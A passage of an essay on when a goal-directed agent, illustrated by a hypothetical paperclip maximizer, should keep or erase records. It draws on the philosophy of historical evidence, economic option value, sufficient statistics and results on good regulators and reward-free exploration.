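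Cleland argues that a crime is easier to prevent than to hide. Preventing a shooting only requires not firing the gun, but hiding it afterwards means removing footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust. Each trace has to be removed separately, because wiping away one footprint leaves the others in place. By the same reasoning, an agent that deletes its main record of an event has usually left other traces behind.

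Even if traces of the past survive, it doesn't follow that anyone can read them. Cleland allows that some may be too small, scattered or complicated for any human to decode. Derek Turner argued in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that even if Lewis is right, the evidence may fail to decide between rival accounts of the past. Historical processes destroy information as well as spreading it. A ball dropped from anywhere on the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so its resting place doesn't show where it was dropped.

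Turner gave the colours of the dinosaurs as an example of something we would probably never know. But in 2010, two teams published colours for feathered dinosaurs, inferred from the shapes of melanosomes, the tiny structures that hold pigment in feathers. One team concluded that *Sinosauropteryx* had chestnut or reddish-brown stripes on its tail. The other reconstructed *Anchiornis* as mostly grey, with black-and-white wings and a reddish-brown crest. Turner (2015), in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, admits that he lost the bet "in dramatic fashion". The method still has critics. According to Lius, in *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years*, a 2019 study put its accuracy at 62%, although the palaeontologist Jakob Vinther, who devised it, says that it is more accurate for black and reddish brown.

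None of this violates the data processing inequality, because the information was never lost. It had been in the rock, in the melanosomes, for more than a hundred million years, but nobody had read it. An agent can easily mistake unread information for lost information. Turner distinguishes betting that nobody will settle a question with present methods from betting that nobody ever will. For dinosaur colours, the first bet would have been right, but the second was wrong.

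Turner still thinks some bets of the second kind are safe. Few animals leave fossils, so the fossil record doesn't contain the exact number of tyrannosaurs alive when the asteroid struck. And no one will find out whether it rained on a given spot 3,000 years ago.

These examples suggest that Cleland's view fits large events and Turner's fits the fine detail of small ones. A large event leaves abundant evidence that it happened. The asteroid left iridium, shocked quartz, glass droplets and soot, and Cleland points out that the case for the impact would still be excellent without the iridium. Fine detail about small events is much more easily lost. Much of what archives hold is detail of this kind, such as the height of a river on a particular day, so Tyler's premise holds better for archived records than for large events like the asteroid impact.

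### Measuring again and finding another copy

Some records are easy to replace because the facts in them are still available. An agent that deletes its table of melting points can measure them again. One that deletes a million digits of pi can recalculate them, and it can rerun a program whose output it has lost if it still has the program and the inputs. Cleland distinguishes classical experiments, which test regularities that show up again whenever someone repeats the conditions, from historical research, which concerns particular events that happen once. A new flood log would in time show how often the river floods, but not whether it flooded in a particular year before the log began. Even when the agent can replace a record, it may have to wait. If it loses ten years of water levels, it needs another ten years to collect a record of the same length.

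A record may also survive as a copy that someone else has. In the 1960s and 1970s, the BBC wiped or threw away many of its own programmes, partly because videotape was expensive and reusable. It had sold film copies of some of them to broadcasters abroad, and in 2013 it announced the recovery of nine lost episodes of *Doctor Who* from Nigeria. Other episodes survived only as sound that viewers had recorded at home. The BBC was lucky that this information survived, since it had no say in how well a station in Nigeria looked after its film.

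Biological descent produces copies too. Sober and Steel show that the present can hold more information about an ancient ancestor than about a more recent one, if the ancient one has many more living descendants. In the two-state system, one descendant after ten steps holds 0.008 bits about the starting state. But if 101 lines start from the same state and flip independently, a majority vote among them recovers that state about 86% of the time, and with 1,001 lines it does so more than 99.9% of the time.

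The vote's accuracy depends on the lines being independent. If all 1,001 lines branched off from a single system at the fifth step, that system would already have been wrong about the start 34% of the time, so no vote among its descendants could be right more than 66% of the time. This again follows from the data processing inequality, because the descendants can't hold more information about the start than that system did.

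### Could a superintelligence reconstruct history?

The roboticist Hans Moravec was extremely optimistic about recovering the past from its traces. In a passage from his book *Mind Children* quoted in The New Atlantis, he imagined "superintelligent archaeologists armed with wonder-instruments" who could reconstruct long-dead people in near-perfect detail from handwriting, medical records, deeply buried objects and anything else that remained. If he was right, a superintelligence could erase its records of the past and rebuild them when it needed them.

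The New Atlantis calls the idea preposterous because the surviving evidence has enormous gaps and is mostly external. The evidence is thin for Isaac Newton and thinner still for his mother. A cinema ticket shows that someone may have seen a film, but not why they went or what they thought of it.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because people often infer one another's thoughts from outward behaviour, and an agent with better models of human minds would presumably do it better. The gaps are the main obstacle. If a destroyed diary page could have been any of $2^{2000}$ equally likely texts, and all the surviving traces together hold 200 bits about which one it was, then about $2^{1800}$ candidates typically remain. A superintelligence may be far better than we are at extracting those 200 bits, but it can't extract more than the traces contain.

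Simulating the past doesn't help an agent choose between histories that fit the surviving traces equally well. *You Only Live Twice* discusses writers who have hoped that simulations could bring back the dead. An agent could run a simulated Newton who fits every surviving trace, but it could also run vast numbers of others who fit equally well and wrote different diaries. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, partly concedes this. He expected powerful minds to replay human history many times, sometimes accurately and sometimes with artistic changes, and thought that the people inside a replay couldn't tell which kind they were in.

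An agent seldom needs near-perfect detail, though. If Tyler's paperclip maximizer wants to know how intelligent life tends to evolve, a rough history that is accurate about the main events might be almost as useful as a complete one. A superintelligence could probably reconstruct much of such a history from fossils and ruins.

But an agent can recover information from fossils and ruins only if it has kept them. They are made of rock, soil and metal, and a paperclip maximizer would want at least the metal for paperclips. Ordinary erosion destroys traces slowly and unevenly, which is why so many survive. An agent that took the planet apart for materials could destroy the archive and the scattered traces at the same time. So the abundance of traces is a poor reason for an agent to be careless with its records, unless it plans to leave most of the world alone.

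### Preventing loss

An agent that decides to keep something can make accidental loss extremely unlikely. Suppose it stores three copies in different places and replaces any lost copies at the end of each year. If each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three that year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Most of the protection comes from replacing lost copies. If the agent restores its three copies every year, it has about a one in ten thousand chance of losing everything over a century. If it made three copies and never replaced them, the chance would be about one in four. Even with yearly restoration, the one in a million annual risk grows to a 63% chance of total loss over a million years, but keeping five copies reduces that to about one in ten thousand.

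Damage can also alter a copy without destroying it, in which case the agent has to detect the change. The usual remedy is to compare copies and go with the majority. If the two-state system above were one bit in an archive, the agent could keep eleven copies and reset them all to the majority value after every step. After ten steps, the majority would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time, compared with 45% for a single uncorrected copy. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on how long advanced AI could keep institutions and their values stable, notes that modern error-correcting codes do much better than plain repetition. With long enough messages, they can make the chance of error arbitrarily small while increasing storage by only a small constant factor.

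Correction by majority vote works because it happens while most of the copies are still right. If errors spread to most of the copies first, the vote will select the errors.

All these figures assume that the copies fail independently. If a disaster that destroys all three sites at once also has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, the yearly risk of total loss is about one in a thousand, and adding a fourth copy exposed to the same disaster barely changes it. Forethought similarly notes that if a meteor hits a computer, no way of encoding the data inside will save it. It proposes spreading copies across the Earth and eventually across space, which would leave only global catastrophes and deliberate action as threats. For an agent with the resources to do this, permanent loss would usually result from its own decision or an enemy's.

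### Which information is irreplaceable?

Let $R$ be a record, $X$ the facts that it concerns, and $W$ everything else that the agent could still observe or calculate after erasing $R$. The record holds something irreplaceable about $X$ when

$$I(X;R\mid W)>0,$$

that is, when it would still reveal something about $X$ to an agent that had already learned everything it could from the rest of the world. For a table of melting points, this quantity is zero as long as there is metal left to melt. For the only log of an old river's levels it is probably large, since mud and tree rings might reveal the worst floods but not the level on each day.

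The condition involves $W$ because some records matter only in combination with others. The key to an encrypted diary may, by itself, have no mutual information with the diary. But if the encrypted text survives, erasing the only key could destroy the whole diary for practical purposes.

A record can be impossible to replace and still be useless. No one could replace the only log of last year's coin tosses, but hardly any agent would have a reason to want it.

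An agent has to estimate $W$, including what later instruments might read from surviving traces, and Turner's lost bet shows how wrong that estimate can be. Whether a record is replaceable also changes as the agent erases things. If two archives are identical and nothing else holds their contents, each is replaceable only while the other exists. An agent that tested both and then erased both would lose everything in them, so after erasing one it has to test the other again.

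## How does uncertainty about the future change the choice to keep or erase?

An agent that keeps a record can still erase it later, but it cannot recover an irreplaceable record once it has erased it. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe the same asymmetry in pollution control. An authority that stops the pollution of a lake can let it resume after learning that the lake was in no danger, but if the authority waits and the lake passes a point of no return, controls come too late. A first step that leaves both options open therefore has extra value when better information is coming.

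Tyler's third premise was that information with no use now might become useful later. That is true of almost anything, so by itself it gives an agent little guidance. Economists have worked out how much weight to give that possibility.

### From wild land to records

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a model of the choice between preserving and developing wild land, and so did Claude Henry. Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) restates the problem with two periods. The owner knows from the start what development would bring in the first period, but learns what it would bring in the second only just before that period begins. Development is irreversible, so the owner has a choice in the second period only if they preserved the land in the first.

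The model applies to records if "develop" is replaced with "erase". Suppose a paperclip maximizer has the only log of a river. If it ever has to build there, the log will be worth 18 clips to it, as the flood log was. Otherwise the log will be worth nothing. The agent puts the chance of building there at 0.1. Storing the log takes 1 clip's worth of material now and 1.5 clips' worth in the second period, and the agent will find out whether it has to build before it uses the second amount. Erasing the log takes no resources.

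On average the log is worth 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 clips, but storing it throughout means 2.5 fewer clips. Keeping it is a net loss of 0.7 clips, so it seems that the agent should erase it.

But that calculation leaves out the option of paying the first bill, waiting for the news, and paying the second bill only if the agent has to build. This plan costs 1 clip for certain and brings in 18 − 1.5 = 16.5 clips with probability 0.1, for an expected total of −1 + 1.65 = 0.65 clips, so the agent should keep the log at least until the news arrives.

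The first calculation was wrong because it replaced an uncertain benefit with its average and then ignored the chance to react to news. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that doing this may seem irrational, but says that this has not stopped "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author". Even an agent that always responds to news can make this mistake. In the 1986 paper, Fisher and Hanemann consider a decision-maker who revises the plan whenever information arrives, but assumes at each step that no more will come. This decision-maker makes the same first choice as one who fixes the whole plan in advance. Either would erase the river log at once, and would have nothing to consult if the order to build came through.

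The general result follows from an inequality. If the record will be worth $v$ and the second bill is $c$, then

$$E[\max(v-c,\,0)]\;\ge\;\max(E[v]-c,\,0).$$

This is Good's theorem applied to the second choice. Learning doesn't help an agent that has already erased the record, so the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for keeping it at the first choice.

### Two option values

Economists measure the benefit of waiting in two ways that are easy to confuse. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates them by asking what the decision-maker is able to do in the second period. In the river example, erasing now is worth 0, and keeping the log now is worth one of three amounts:

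- If the agent must then keep it for good, $V^n=-1+1.8-1.5=-0.7$.
- If the agent can choose again but learns nothing first, $V^p=-1+\max(1.8-1.5,\,0)=-0.7$.
- If the agent can choose again after learning, $V^l=-1+0.1\times16.5=0.65$.

Quasi-option value is the value of being able to learn more before deciding, given that the agent has not taken the irreversible step. Here it is $V^l-V^p=1.35$ clips, because nine times out of ten the agent learns that the log is useless and avoids the second charge of 1.5 clips.

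The other measure comes from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who compared an investment opportunity to a financial option. Their option value is the best the agent can do if it is free to wait and learn, less the best it can do if it must choose now and for good:

$$\max(0,\;0.65)-\max(0,\;-0.7)=0.65.$$

The two measures differ by 0.7 clips, the net value of erasing the log now rather than keeping it for good. Traeger proves a rule that connects them. An agent should put off the irreversible step if the quasi-option value, plus what he calls the simple option value, exceeds the net value of taking the step now rather than never. The simple option value is the benefit of being able to take the step later even if the agent learns nothing. It is zero here because, after the first bill, the expected 1.8 clips from keeping the log still exceed the second bill of 1.5. If the second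 bill were 2, an agent that learned nothing would erase the log at that point, and the simple option value would be 0.2.

A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify keeping a record. If the first storage bill rises from 1 clip to 2, the quasi-option value is still 1.35 clips, because learning still saves the same amount later. But erasing now is then 1.7 clips better than keeping the log for good, which is more than the 1.35 clips gained from learning. The agent should therefore erase the log, and the Dixit–Pindyck value falls to zero.

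Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent. His derivation subtracts one maximum from another and cancels the terms that appear in both, which is valid only if waiting is the better choice in each. In the river example, an agent that expected to learn nothing would erase the log now, so the terms do not cancel. Fisher's final formula gives 1.35, but the actual difference is 0.65. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, also confuses the two measures. It cites Traeger's distinction but concludes that the two values are the same, and its own formula for quasi-option value would give 0.65 here.

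The smaller figure is also the value of information, in the sense used for the flood log, because the agent expects 0.65 clips if it can learn before the second choice and 0 if it cannot.

Neither figure should be added to the value of keeping the log. According to the OECD chapter, quasi-option value is a gain from making better decisions, so a decision-maker who already plans ahead doesn't need to calculate it. An agent that worked out the correct 0.65 and then added 1.35 for "keeping its options open" would count the same savings twice. It would keep storing logs until the first bill reached 3 clips, although it should stop at 1.65.

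### What the result depends on

If the agent could restore an erased log, it would have less reason to keep it. Suppose the agent would lose $r$ clips by restoring the log. Erasing it now saves 1 clip for certain, and the agent has only a one in ten chance of needing to restore it, so it should erase the log whenever $r$ is below 10. Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way, and that the word needs a more careful definition. The choice between keeping and erasing depends on how many clips the agent would lose by getting the record back, including any lost through delay.

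Uncertainty also matters, but only when combined with learning. In the table, the log's average value stays at 1.8 clips but comes from fewer and fewer cases.

| Chance that the agent needs the log | Worth if needed | Keeping it, with no news before the second bill | Keeping it, with news before the second bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | −0.7 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 18 | −0.7 | 0.65 |
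| 0.01 | 180 | −0.7 | 0.785 |

The third column never changes because an agent that values clips in proportion to their number is risk-neutral. If it will learn nothing in time, the spread of possible values makes no difference to it, so not knowing what will turn out to be useful gives it no reason to keep more than the average value justifies. The fourth column rises but never reaches 0.8, because learning can save at most the second bill.

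A risk-averse agent might care about the spread of possible outcomes for its own sake, for instance if it wanted the log as insurance against a disaster. Arrow and Fisher's result does not depend on risk aversion, and *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) also separates the two.

An imperfect forecast can still make the log worth keeping if it gives few enough false alarms. Suppose the forecast never misses a real need but gives a false alarm in a third of the other cases. The agent then pays the second bill with probability 0.4, and keeping the log is worth 1.8 − 1 − 0.6 = 0.2 clips. If false alarms occur in half of the other cases, the value of keeping the log falls just below zero, and the agent should erase it.

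The choice also depends on whether the agent can learn something by erasing a record. In the 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann assume that learning does not depend on whether the owner develops the land, since people find out what a wild species is good for by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. The assumption fits the river log, because deleting the log would not affect whether the order to build comes. It fits other records less well. An agent with a thousand similar logs might delete ten to see whether anything goes wrong. The result would come too late to save those ten but could help the agent decide what to do with the rest.

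An agent may also be able to get the information immediately. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, notes that uncertainty can favour either waiting or spending a limited amount to learn before committing. Suppose the agent were unsure only whether anyone could read the river log, and could find out today by using half a clip on an inspection. Inspecting first is worth −0.5 + 0.1 × (18 − 2.5) = 1.05 clips, compared with 0.65 for storing the log and waiting. An agent that is unsure about its records may therefore do better to inspect them now than to store them all and wait.

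*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats a warning from earlier research that not every sequence of decisions is a real option. The decision-maker needs a credible right to choose later and a limit on how much it can lose, and it must actually make the later decision. People with full attics and hard drives tend to fail the last condition. An agent that keeps the river log "for now" and never reconsiders has chosen the plan worth −0.7.

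The limit on losses can also fail. If a rival copies the log during the first period, erasing the original will not undo the theft, so keeping the log can be irreversible too. The OECD chapter finds a similar pair of irreversibilities in climate policy, where a government cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions or reverse the warming that follows if it holds back.

Some records are permanently lost if no one acts. Film decays unless someone copies it, much as the lake in the 1986 paper deteriorates unless someone controls the pollution. In these cases, the asymmetry between keeping and erasing is a reason to act early, because putting off the decision is in effect deciding to lose the record.

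All these examples treat keeping as a yes-or-no choice. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for choices of that kind and for benefits that rise linearly with the amount developed. It is less clear whether the prospect of learning should also lead an agent to keep a larger share of an archive. Work by Larry Epstein in 1980, and by others since, suggested that this effect often fails when the choice is continuous and the benefits are not linear. Narain and colleagues reply that several of the conditions in that literature are sufficient for the effect but not necessary, so the effect may hold even when those conditions are not met. They accept two exceptions, but regard them as special and probably unimportant in practice.

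### How large is the effect?

Plant breeding offers a case close to record-keeping. In the 1970s a search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, turned up a perennial wild relative of corn that is immune to several major corn viruses. If someone had ploughed up the area first, the plant's genetic information would have been lost. Fisher and Hanemann based a partly hypothetical calculation on the find. They put the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.111 billion and that of preserving it at $0.763 billion. The chance to learn about a new corn before deciding was worth $328 million. A planner who ignored that chance would develop the land for any first-period advantage, while one who took it into account would require an advantage of more than $328 million.

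That is a large sum, but a big enough immediate gain would still outweigh it. Field studies are few, and their results vary. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, where uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to other countries. Another study surveyed 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake. On average, the compensation they required for committing at once, rather than waiting a year to learn more, was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

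### Does preserving possibilities always win?

Some writers want a rule that doesn't need such estimates. In an essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Nero starts from the axiom that under radical uncertainty about future value, "preserving possibilities weakly dominates eliminating them". Nero concludes that rational policies must give priority to preserving anything whose loss would destroy a lot of irreplaceable information, and applies this to matters from public health to prisons.

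One option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible outcome and better in at least one. Keeping the river log does not meet this demanding standard.

| Plan | The log proves useless | The log proves to be worth 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Erase now | 0 | 0 |
| Keep, then decide after learning | −1 | 15.5 |
| Keep for good | −2.5 | 15.5 |

Keeping the log and deciding later weakly dominates keeping it for good, but it does not dominate erasing, because the agent is 1 clip worse off if the log turns out to be useless. If storage were free, the middle row would be 0 and 18, and the axiom would be correct for this case. With any first bill above zero, the axiom is incorrect, however valuable the log might be.

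The axiom still fails under radical uncertainty, because dominance does not depend on probabilities. The uncertainty only makes the choice harder once dominance has failed. An expected utility maximizer keeps the log if the chance of needing it is above about 6% (1/16.5). An agent that cannot say whether the chance is above or below 6% needs another rule, and the usual ones disagree. If it picks the plan with the best worst case, it erases the log, since the worst result of erasing is 0 and the worst result of keeping is −1. If it minimizes its maximum regret, it keeps the log, because it would regret a wasted clip much less than the loss of 15.5.

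The axiom is probably appealing because we can imagine that second regret. But what an agent might regret depends on which futures it considers. If any record might one day be worth a billion paperclips, the agent should keep every record, but anything else it could build in the same space might be worth that much too. When there is room for only one of two logs, keeping either one eliminates a possibility, so a rule against eliminating possibilities doesn't determine which to keep.

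*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the source of the theorem that Thorstad attacks, proves something weaker than dominance, because its result covers most goals but not all. In that result, an observer is uncertain about the agent's goal, whereas the agent with the river log knows its goal and is waiting for news. The paper's simplest case shows how small the advantage of keeping options open can be. If an agent's liking for each final state is a random number between 0 and 1, having only one state available is worth 1/2 on average, and a choice between two is worth 2/3. The second option adds 1/6, so an agent with a random goal loses on average if keeping it open sacrifices more value than that. *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* (2025) applies the same test to engineering. It defines a "value of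 optionality" as the average improvement that extra choices bring to a decision, and those choices are worth paying for only when that improvement exceeds their cost.

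## Must the agent keep the original data, or is a summary enough?

Instead of keeping or erasing a whole record, an agent can summarize it and erase the original. By the data processing inequality, the summary can't hold more information about the past than the original did, but it sometimes holds just as much about what the agent needs to know. In that case, the agent loses nothing by erasing the original, provided its model of the world is correct. If the model is wrong, the original may have been the only evidence of the mistake.

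### Sufficient statistics

Suppose an agent flips a coin 100 times to find out how often it lands heads. It assumes that the flips are independent and that the chance of heads, $p$, is the same each time. The probability of any particular sequence with $h$ heads is then

$$p^{h}(1-p)^{100-h}.$$

This formula does not depend on the order of the flips. Two sequences with the same number of heads are equally probable whatever $p$ is, so they support the same conclusions about $p$. This makes the number of heads a sufficient statistic, a summary that is as informative about the unknown quantity as the full data if the assumed model is right.

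The full sequence takes 100 bits to store. The number of heads has 101 possible values, so it fits in 7 bits. If the agent flips the coin again, it can update its totals without looking at any earlier flip.

Now suppose 50 of the flips came up heads, 15 of them in the first 50 flips and 35 in the last 50. The total alone looks like the result of an ordinary fair coin, but an agent that kept the sequence has reason to suspect that $p$ changed. If $p$ had stayed the same, every order of 50 heads and 50 tails would be equally likely, and a split between the halves at least this uneven would occur only about once in 8,000 times.

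How much the agent needs to keep therefore depends on what it suspects. If it thinks the coin may have changed exactly halfway through, it needs a separate total for each half, which takes 12 bits. If it thinks the coin may have changed after any flip, it needs to know how many heads had come up by each point. That amounts to knowing the whole sequence, so it needs all 100 bits.

The order of the flips could not help the agent estimate $p$, but it was the only evidence about whether there was a single $p$ to estimate. This is a general problem with sufficient statistics. The details they leave out are irrelevant if the model is right, but are often the ones an agent would use to check it.

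### The posterior as a memory

An agent's posterior is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world after taking its evidence into account. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, cites a classical result from control theory that the posterior is a sufficient statistic for choosing actions in a partly hidden world. This means that an agent with a correct model of the world can act as well from its posterior as from its whole history.

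Suppose that a river has wet spells and dry spells, which the agent cannot observe directly. Each year there is a 10% chance that one kind of spell gives way to the other. The river floods in 60% of years during wet spells and in 20% of years during dry ones. The agent begins by giving a wet spell a probability of 0.5. A flood raises this to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.2}=0.75.$$

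The spell may change before next year, so the probability that next year is wet is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If next year passes without a flood, the same rule lowers the probability to about 0.54. Each step uses only the previous probability and the latest observation, so even after a thousand years the agent needs only one number. If two histories lead to the same number, the agent should act the same way from then on.

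This works because the agent already knows how often spells change and how often each kind brings floods. If it were unsure of those rates, its posterior would have to cover them too, and one number would not be enough.

A posterior can take up more space than the data behind it. If an agent is unsure about 40 yes-or-no facts that all depend on one another, a full list of its probabilities has about a trillion entries. If the agent worked out those probabilities from a thousand readings and a known rule, it would save space by storing the readings and the rule instead.

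### What to remember when the task is unknown

The posterior is enough, but an agent might manage with less. The title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that acts to control an outcome, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. If the title were right, no agent could control the world well without a model of it.

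John Wentworth argued in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the paper proves much less than this. Its proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. It then shows that if a regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible and uses no unnecessary randomness, it always responds to the same state in the same way. By this standard, a device that copied its input to its output could count as a model.

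Wentworth first changed the aim to maximizing expected utility and allowed the regulator to have imperfect information. The simplest regulator that does this chooses its action according to its posterior. But it might do so without storing anything like a posterior, for example by looking up each input in a table. To prove something about what an agent must store, Wentworth added a memory and a second batch of data:

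1. Data $X$ arrives and gives the agent information about a system $S$.
2. The agent keeps a memory $M$, made from $X$, and loses the rest of $X$.
3. More data, $Y$, arrives and determines which task the agent faces.
4. The agent chooses an action using only $M$ and $Y$. How well it does depends on the action, the system and the task.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The agent's decisions maximize its expected utility.
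- The agent receives $X$ before $Y$ and has to carry information from the first stage to the second.
- Memory is costly, so $M$ contains as little information as it can without making the decisions worse.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that, whenever two values of $X$ lead to different posteriors over $S$, at least one value of $Y$ calls for different actions.

Under these conditions, the smallest optimal memory is equivalent to the posterior over the system. The agent can encode the posterior however it likes, but for any two possible values $x$ and $x'$ of the first batch,

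$$M(x)=M(x')\quad\text{exactly when}\quad P(S\mid x)=P(S\mid x').$$

If $x$ and $x'$ lead to the same posterior, the agent faces the same decision problem after either one, whatever $Y$ turns out to be, so its memory doesn't need to distinguish between them. If they lead to different posteriors, the fourth condition guarantees a task for which the best actions differ. An agent with the same memory in both cases would act the same way in both and be wrong in at least one.

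The flood log illustrates how much the task matters. Suppose the log records whether the low site flooded in each of the last 100 years. The agent assumes that the years are independent and the flood rate is fixed, and before seeing the log it considered every rate equally likely. If $d$ of the 100 years were dry, the probability that next year will be dry is $(d+1)/102$. As before, a factory on the low site makes 100 clips if the site stays dry and none if it floods.

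If the agent knows that a factory on the hill would make 70 clips, it should build on the low site whenever the log shows at least 71 dry years. It only needs to remember whether there were that many, which takes 1 bit. Now suppose the agent will not learn the hill factory's output until later, and that it could be anything from 0 to 100 clips. For any two totals of dry years, there is some possible output that makes the low site better for one total and the hill better for the other. So the agent has to remember the total, which takes 7 bits. It does not need to remember which years were dry, which would take 100 bits.

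The increase from 1 bit to 7 supports Tyler's premise that useless information might become useful later, because an agent that doesn't know what it will have to do must remember more. But the agent can still delete the log, as long as its model is right. The total is a record in the broad sense that it carries information about the past, but it preserves far less of the past than the museums Tyler predicted.

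### Agents that are less than perfect

Wentworth's theorem assumes that the agent makes the best possible decisions, and no real agent does. Nayebi proves a similar result for agents that only do well on average. Suppose an agent must bet on whether a flood will come after one of two equally common histories, one that makes a flood 80% likely and another that makes it 20% likely. An agent that remembered which history had occurred would win 80% of its bets. An agent whose memory was the same after both would have to make the same bet each time, and would win only half. Nayebi's theorem gives a minimum loss for agents that merge such pairs of histories, based on how often the pairs come up and how strongly the histories in them disagree. An agent that loses less than this minimum must distinguish the histories in at least one of those pairs.

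Which states the agent needs to distinguish still depends on its tasks. Nayebi points out that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish between states that its goals never test. Nayebi also finds that, in a fully observable world, an agent needs an accurate model of how the world responds to actions to do well at goals spread over many attempts, but not at goals that end after one attempt. This fits Tyler's remark that a paperclip maximizer with too short a look-ahead will not bother to remember its history.

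Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) keeps Conant and Ashby's aim of making the outcome predictable, but lets the regulator have imperfect information. The regulator again acts according to its posterior. Harwood stresses that this result describes the regulator's behaviour and leaves open what happens inside it. The same caution applies to Wentworth's first result, but not to the theorem about memory, in which the information has to pass through $M$.

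Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them using its sensor readings. Their proof covers deterministic systems, in which a belief is a set of states that the agent treats as possible. But the beliefs may be trivial. A heater that always runs at the same power might keep a well-insulated room between 19°C and 25°C without remembering anything. So success at one task is poor evidence that an agent keeps records, or that it would do better if it did. An agent has reason to remember more when it could face many different tasks.

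### How much more data does an unknown task require?

In Wentworth's theorem, the agent already has its data. *Reward-free exploration* is the study of how much data an agent should collect before it knows its task. It is part of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the problem into two phases. The agent first explores an unfamiliar environment without receiving rewards. It then learns what the rewards are and has to use the data it collected to find a nearly optimal way to earn them, without exploring further.

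The method takes each state of the environment in turn and learns a strategy for reaching it, as if that were the goal. The agent then picks among these strategies at random, so that it visits every state it has a reasonable chance of reaching. It can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, since they hardly affect how well any strategy does.

Suppose that there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, and the agent wants to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result. Leaving aside logarithms and the length of each trial, the number of trials that it needs grows as

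$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ if it knows the rewards in advance, and as }\ \frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

Preparing for any possible reward therefore multiplies the data needed by about $S$, the number of states. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this factor. Part of the reason, according to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that an agent that seldom visits some state would do badly at a task in which only that state matters. The survey estimates that once the agent has more than about $S$ tasks, exploring once to cover every possible task takes less data than exploring separately for each task it has.

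Most of the extra data an agent needs when it doesn't know its task is for preparing for every possible task. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that explores without seeing its tasks, which are limited in number and fixed independently of the data it collects. If the agent needs high accuracy, the data it requires grows at the same rate as for one known task, apart from logarithmic factors. The extra factor of $S$ returns only if there can be any number of tasks, including ones that an adversary designs to exploit gaps in the data.

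Unlike these agents, a paperclip maximizer always knows its final goal, but it may not know which instrumental goals it will have, such as finding a new source of iron or defending a factory. If those goals depend only on geology and weather, Li and colleagues' result suggests that preparing for them takes little extra data. Tyler's hostile aliens are closer to the harder case, because an enemy that knew what the agent had failed to learn could exploit that ignorance.

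Even an agent that prepares for every task does not need its raw history. In Jin and colleagues' method, the agent plans from estimates of how often each action in each state leads to each possible next state. It can calculate these estimates from counts and erase the records of individual trials. As with the coin, erasing them is safe only if the model is right, which here means that the agent's list of states includes every difference that matters.

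An agent that studies the past also can't go back and observe it again to fill a gap. If nobody counted something at the time, the agent can count it later only if the original records survive.

### When the model may be wrong

Suppose the agent with the coin kept only its total of 50 heads. It then hears that someone may have swapped the coin halfway through, replacing one that landed heads 30% of the time with one that landed heads 70% of the time. The total is little help in deciding whether this happened, since it favours a swap over a single fair coin by only about 1.1 to 1. The full sequence, with 15 heads in the first half and 35 in the second, would have favoured a swap by about 3,700 to 1.

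A posterior has the same weakness. To update it, the agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how strongly that hypothesis predicted the new evidence, then rescales the results. This can't raise a hypothesis from a probability of zero, and it leaves out any hypothesis the agent hasn't thought of. When the agent does think of a new hypothesis, it needs to know how well that hypothesis would have predicted all the old evidence, and for that it generally needs the old evidence itself.

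*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that has plenty of data but describes the world using the wrong features. It confidently fits the wrong function, and more data of the same kind cannot correct the error. The agent has to use different features, which may require details that its old summaries left out. The survey also mentions clinical trials, in which researchers sometimes reanalyse the data to answer questions that weren't specified when the trial was designed. They often couldn't do this if they had kept only the average result for the original question.

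The agent could in principle avoid the problem by including every conceivable hypothesis in its posterior from the start, but then its summary would no longer be much smaller than the data. In the coin example, the sufficient statistic grew from 7 bits to the full 100 once the agent allowed that the coin might have changed after any flip. So the case for keeping raw data doesn't conflict with Wentworth's theorem. If an agent considers enough hypotheses, its posterior preserves almost every detail of the data, and the simplest way to store that posterior may be to keep the data.

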